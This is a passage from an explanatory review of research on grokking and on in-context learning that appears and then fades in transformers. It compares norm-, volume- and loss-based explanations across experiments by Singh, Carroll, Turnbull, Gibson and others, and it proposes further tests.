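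WanD's success also has more than one possible cause. The gradient of ln L is the gradient of L divided by L, so when the loss is one millionth, the gradient of ln L is a million times larger than that of L. This could keep the network moving after memorisation even without noise, although Adam makes a similar correction. Running WanD without noise would show whether random exploration is necessary.

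In some further tests on x² + y, a mixture of WanD and AdamW generalised up to nearly three times as fast as AdamW. The share of each optimiser depended on the current test accuracy, so the held-out answers influenced training and the comparison is not fair. Zhang and colleagues describe WanD as a proof of concept that is sensitive to its settings and unstable close to generalisation.

### Swapping weights within a layer

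In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the comparison with glass by disturbing the network during training. They trained the same kind of transformer on x² + y modulo 67 and tracked its weights. Soon after the network memorised the training data, the weights moved very slowly and in nearly a straight line.

They described the shape of the path by its fractal dimension, which compares the distance travelled with the distance from the starting point. The dimension is 1 for a straight line and 2 for a random walk. Whenever a layer's dimension fell below 1.1 over 20 epochs, they swapped randomly chosen pairs of weights in that layer. They cancelled the swap if the training loss rose above its value at the start of training.

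With these swaps and ordinary Adam, networks reached 99% test accuracy after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW. Both figures are averages over 20 runs, with each method tuned to be as fast as possible. Adding large random noise to the weights also shortened the delay.

Swapping two weights leaves the norm unchanged. If weights of 0.3 and −0.8 change places, the sum of their squares is still 0.73. The swap itself therefore cannot help by shrinking the weights, and the Adam runs had no weight decay. But the norm could change between swaps, when Adam takes large steps to repair the damage. Chan and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved, not their norm, so the experiment is not a test at a fixed norm.

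The results fit the idea that generalising networks are easy to reach once something perturbs the network. However, the limit on the loss is very permissive, since an untrained network does no better than guessing. A swap could erase much of the stored table and let the network relearn the task from partly formed features. That would speed up generalisation even if the generalising region were not larger.

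### From the networks available to the one training finds

Counts of random networks show what to expect from an optimiser with no preference among the networks that fit the training data. Good generalisation can be typical of these networks without any pressure towards a low norm, as in Pakman and colleagues' binary networks, or rare, as among those that fit Peleg and Hein's 16 images. How common it is depends on the task, the architecture and the amount of data.

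On small sets of images, gradient descent usually finds rarer networks that generalise better than the typical network that fits the training data. In modular arithmetic, AdamW first finds rarer networks that generalise worse, then takes thousands of steps to leave them. An explanation based only on volume predicts neither result. As Scherlis and Belrose point out, the volume hypothesis also requires the optimiser to respond to volume, and counting solutions doesn't test whether it does.

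Trained and random networks with the same test accuracy may have reached it in different ways or compute their answers differently. Two networks can both score 75% and make different mistakes. The million-run comparison by Mingard and colleagues was more informative about differences in mistakes because it compared the probabilities of complete sets of answers.

A similar comparison on modular addition would show how the counts relate to training. Researchers could draw memorising networks from the Wang-Landau sampler at several norms, train each one with and without noise, and record how often it switches to the trigonometric algorithm. If switching depends on volume, noise should make it more frequent even among networks with the same norm and margin. If it depends on efficiency, networks should switch without noise, and their margins should grow relative to their norms as they switch.

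## In-context learning as a test outside modular arithmetic

In grokking, a network ends up with the more general solution, so any theory that predicts generalisation can look right. Some transformers instead learn a general strategy first and lose it with more training. That strategy is in-context learning, in which a network works out a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, can infer that it should translate the fourth. In-weights learning instead relies on associations stored in the weights during training.

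### A task that both strategies can solve

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, designed a task that a network could solve with either strategy. Each training sequence had eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image for the network to label. There were 1,600 characters with 20 images each, and every character kept the same label throughout training. Three of the eight labelled images showed the same character as the ninth. The network could therefore copy the label from a matching image or recall it from its weights.

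Two tests distinguished the strategies. The first randomly relabeled the characters 0 or 1 in each sequence, so stored labels were useless and guessing scored 50%. In the second, none of the eight images matched the ninth, so only stored labels could help.

The main networks had 12 layers and trained for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared and then faded, while in-weights accuracy rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so the ability had looked permanent. In-context learning faded more slowly with more characters or a wider network.

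### What weight decay preserves

When Singh and colleagues added a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, in-context learning declined more slowly. As they raised the penalty's strength towards 0.0001, the decline stopped, at least for as long as they trained, and in-weights learning faded instead. Above 0.0001, in-context learning became temporary again and in-weights learning never developed. They concluded from the penalty's effect, without measuring the norms directly, that in-context learning has the lower norm.

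Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains the result, because in-context learning is the general algorithm here and weight decay should favour it once there is enough data. In-context learning fades more slowly when there are more characters, which fits this explanation, although each character also appears less often, which slows memorising.

Their suggestion does not explain why in-context learning fades without weight decay, because the bias towards efficient circuits that they attribute to gradient descent itself should still preserve it. Either that bias is very weak or something stronger outweighs it, and the obvious candidate is a lower training loss for in-weights learning. The network also learns the general strategy first here, the reverse of the order in grokking, and the theory does not explain either order.

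Weight decay can even cause in-context learning to fade. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, trained a one-layer transformer to label random vectors. In-context learning faded only when they penalised the attention weights, which find the match, more heavily than the weights of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which stores the labels. In their simplified model, the two parts produce separate logits that are added together, as in Varma and colleagues' theory. Once in-context learning explains most of the loss, memorising slows but continues, and the heavier penalty then removes the attention circuit.

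Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments are consistent with this. Penalising only the attention layers did not preserve in-context learning, but penalising only the MLP layers or the image encoder helped to preserve it. Both results are consistent with the norm account if the relevant norm is the one that training penalises. In that case, though, weight decay has no general tendency to favour generalisation, because its effect depends on which weights it shrinks.

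### Competing strategies that share a layer

The follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on 12,800 characters, with only two labelled images per sequence. The strategy that replaced in-context learning was a hybrid. The network recalled the character's label from its weights, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence, even next to the wrong image. It then chose correctly between the two labels 98.7% of the time. When the correct label was absent, it gave the right answer only about 0.08% of the time.

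Singh and colleagues exchanged layers between saved copies of a network and found that the second layer hardly changed during the switch. The change was in the first layer, where attention heads stopped attending from each label to the image before it and attended to the label itself. The shared second layer also helped in-context learning to form. A new network barely learned on data that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had finished training on the ordinary data. The strategies therefore cooperate as well as compete, and their efficiency is hard to measure because they share much of the norm.

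To explain the fading, Singh and colleagues built a small mathematical model in which a fast mechanism and a slow one share some parts. A constant in the loss determines how much worse the fast mechanism is when both are fully trained. The fast mechanism appeared and then faded when the constant was 0.1, but it stayed when the constant was zero.

They then looked for a way to remove this disadvantage in a real transformer. In-context learning requires matching two different drawings of the same character, which attention does imperfectly. When they made the matching image identical to the one the network had to label, in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in 12-layer networks with this change, although it had only partly faded in those networks without the change.

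This is good evidence that unequal loss drives the fading, but the change may also have made in-context learning more efficient as well as more accurate. An image's vector usually matches itself more strongly than it matches another drawing's, so smaller attention weights might be enough to find the match.

### Temporary ridge regression

The difference in loss is easier to establish in a numerical task. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) gave transformers sequences of inputs x and outputs y = t·x + noise. The hidden rule t is a list of eight numbers that stays the same within a sequence, and the network must predict each y from the examples before it. During training, every t came from a fixed set of M rules.

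A general solution is ridge regression, which estimates t from the examples, assuming t came from a Gaussian distribution, and also works for new rules. A specialised solution stores the M rules and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. For any finite M, the specialised solution has the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution, so ridge regression can only match it approximately.

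Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, without weight decay. With between 16 and 128 training rules, the networks' error on new rules fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks specialised. With 362 or more, the networks stayed close to ridge regression.

Their explanation is the free-energy trade-off between loss and the LLC. If ridge regression has a higher loss but a lower LLC than the specialised solution, the posterior favours ridge regression at first and the specialised solution once there are enough examples. The switch comes later when the loss gap is smaller. With an LLC gap of 20, it comes at about 20,000 examples for a loss gap of 0.01 and at about 250,000 for a loss gap of 0.001. Treating training time as the number of examples is more natural here than in grokking, because every step uses new sequences.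 It is still an analogy, since the networks were trained with Adam, not sampled from a posterior.

The measurements broadly fit this explanation. The loss gap between the two ideal solutions shrank as M grew. The estimated LLC of the specialised networks rose with M and passed that of the ridge networks at around the values of M where ridge regression began to appear temporarily. However, the estimates for specialised networks levelled off above M = 32, and some of the sampling runs for small M had not settled. Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC of ridge regression from networks trained on other sets of rules, because the temporary ridge solutions were not available at the end of training. During training, the LLC jumped near the switch for some values of M but showed no clear jump for others.

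They note that this trade-off does not explain grokking. If two solutions have equal loss, the leading terms favour the one with the lower LLC at every n, so these terms do not explain why a network would memorise first. Smaller terms in the free energy might explain this, as might the speed at which training finds each solution.

### Other explanations of the same switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, also explain the switch by loss and complexity, but they measure complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. In their model, the log odds in favour of memorising after N training steps are

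bN^(1−a)ΔL − ΔC,

where ΔL is memorising's advantage in loss and ΔC is its extra complexity. After fitting only three numbers (a, b and a power that scales the complexity), they predicted transformers' outputs throughout training on three kinds of task, with a mean R² of 0.97 on regression. The model also predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, and most of the measured times agreed.

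This success does not show whether the complexity term stands for norm, volume or neither. Compressed size grows with the number of stored tasks, but the norm and the LLC of a network that stores them presumably grow too. Any of the three might give a similar curve when scaled with a fitted power.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether two competing circuits are necessary. They studied in-context regression in kernel models, which have fixed features and so cannot form new circuits. These models also generalised first and memorised later. The memorising solution is a sum of simple and complicated terms, and the simple terms alone are close to ridge regression. The model learns the simple terms first, so it generalises while it is still underfitting. In kernel models, the terms learned last also need the most norm for their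 size, so weight decay would hold the model near the generalising stage even without competing circuits.

Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on 12-layer transformers. The complicated terms depend on how the set of training rules departs from a Gaussian distribution. When they chose rules that removed one such departure, the excess kurtosis, the network kept generalising for the whole run. When they removed only part of it, the network memorised later than usual. Every set had 256 rules, so the number of rules cannot explain the difference. To explain it with norm or LLC, one would have to show that the norm or LLC needed to store the rules depends on their statistics.

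It is also unclear why networks trained on many rules never specialise, since the free-energy argument predicts that they eventually should. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) offer an answer in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained networks on sequences generated by a fixed number of Markov chains, each a table of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one. With few chains, the network memorised them before it could learn the general solution, which Gibson and colleagues attribute to the relative speeds of the two circuits. With an intermediate number, it generalised first and then memorised as the training loss fell further. The generalising stage became about four times as long each time the distance between the number of chains and an upper limit halved. Gibson and colleagues suggest that beyond this limit the network can't encode and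 retrieve the chains reliably, so it can't reach the memorising solution, even though that solution has a lower loss.

### Separating loss from norm and volume

| Experiment | Strategy that fades | Training loss of its replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, modular addition | Stored table | Nearly equal |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | In-context learning | Probably lower, but not measured separately |
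| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | In-context learning | Probably lower, since removing a likely handicap stopped the fading |
| Nguyen and Reddy | In-context learning | Not compared |
| Carroll and colleagues | Ridge regression | Lower, by calculation |
| Gibson and colleagues | General prediction from observed transitions | Lower |

Selection therefore may not favour generalisation under either the norm account or the volume account. A small difference in loss can also outweigh both norm and volume. With weight decay of strength α, the replacement has the lower penalised loss if it reduces the unpenalised loss by more than α/2 times its extra squared norm. At α = 0.0001, an extra squared norm of 100 offsets a loss gap of only 0.005, and without weight decay it offsets nothing. In the free energy, a loss gap of 0.001 per example over the roughly 150 million sequences in Carroll and colleagues'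 runs would outweigh an LLC difference of up to about 8,000.

Which strategy is more efficient may also depend on the loss. In-context learning could reach a moderate loss with less norm than in-weights learning, but its imperfect matching could keep it from reaching the lowest loss at any norm. It would then persist under moderate weight decay and fade without it, as it did in the 2023 experiments.

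The most useful measurement would be the norm and volume of each strategy at the same training loss. Researchers could train networks on data that only one strategy can solve, using several strengths of weight decay, and then compare their losses on the same ordinary sequences. Singh and colleagues trained such single-strategy networks in 2023 but did not compare their norms. To compare volumes, researchers would also need networks with the same norm as well as the same loss.

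Researchers could then equalise the losses in ordinary training, for example by adjusting how closely the context images match, and look for a setting in which one strategy needs less norm but the other fills more volume. If norm determines the outcome, stronger weight decay should favour the lower-norm strategy, and added noise should make little difference. If volume determines it, enough noise should move networks to the higher-volume strategy even without weight decay.
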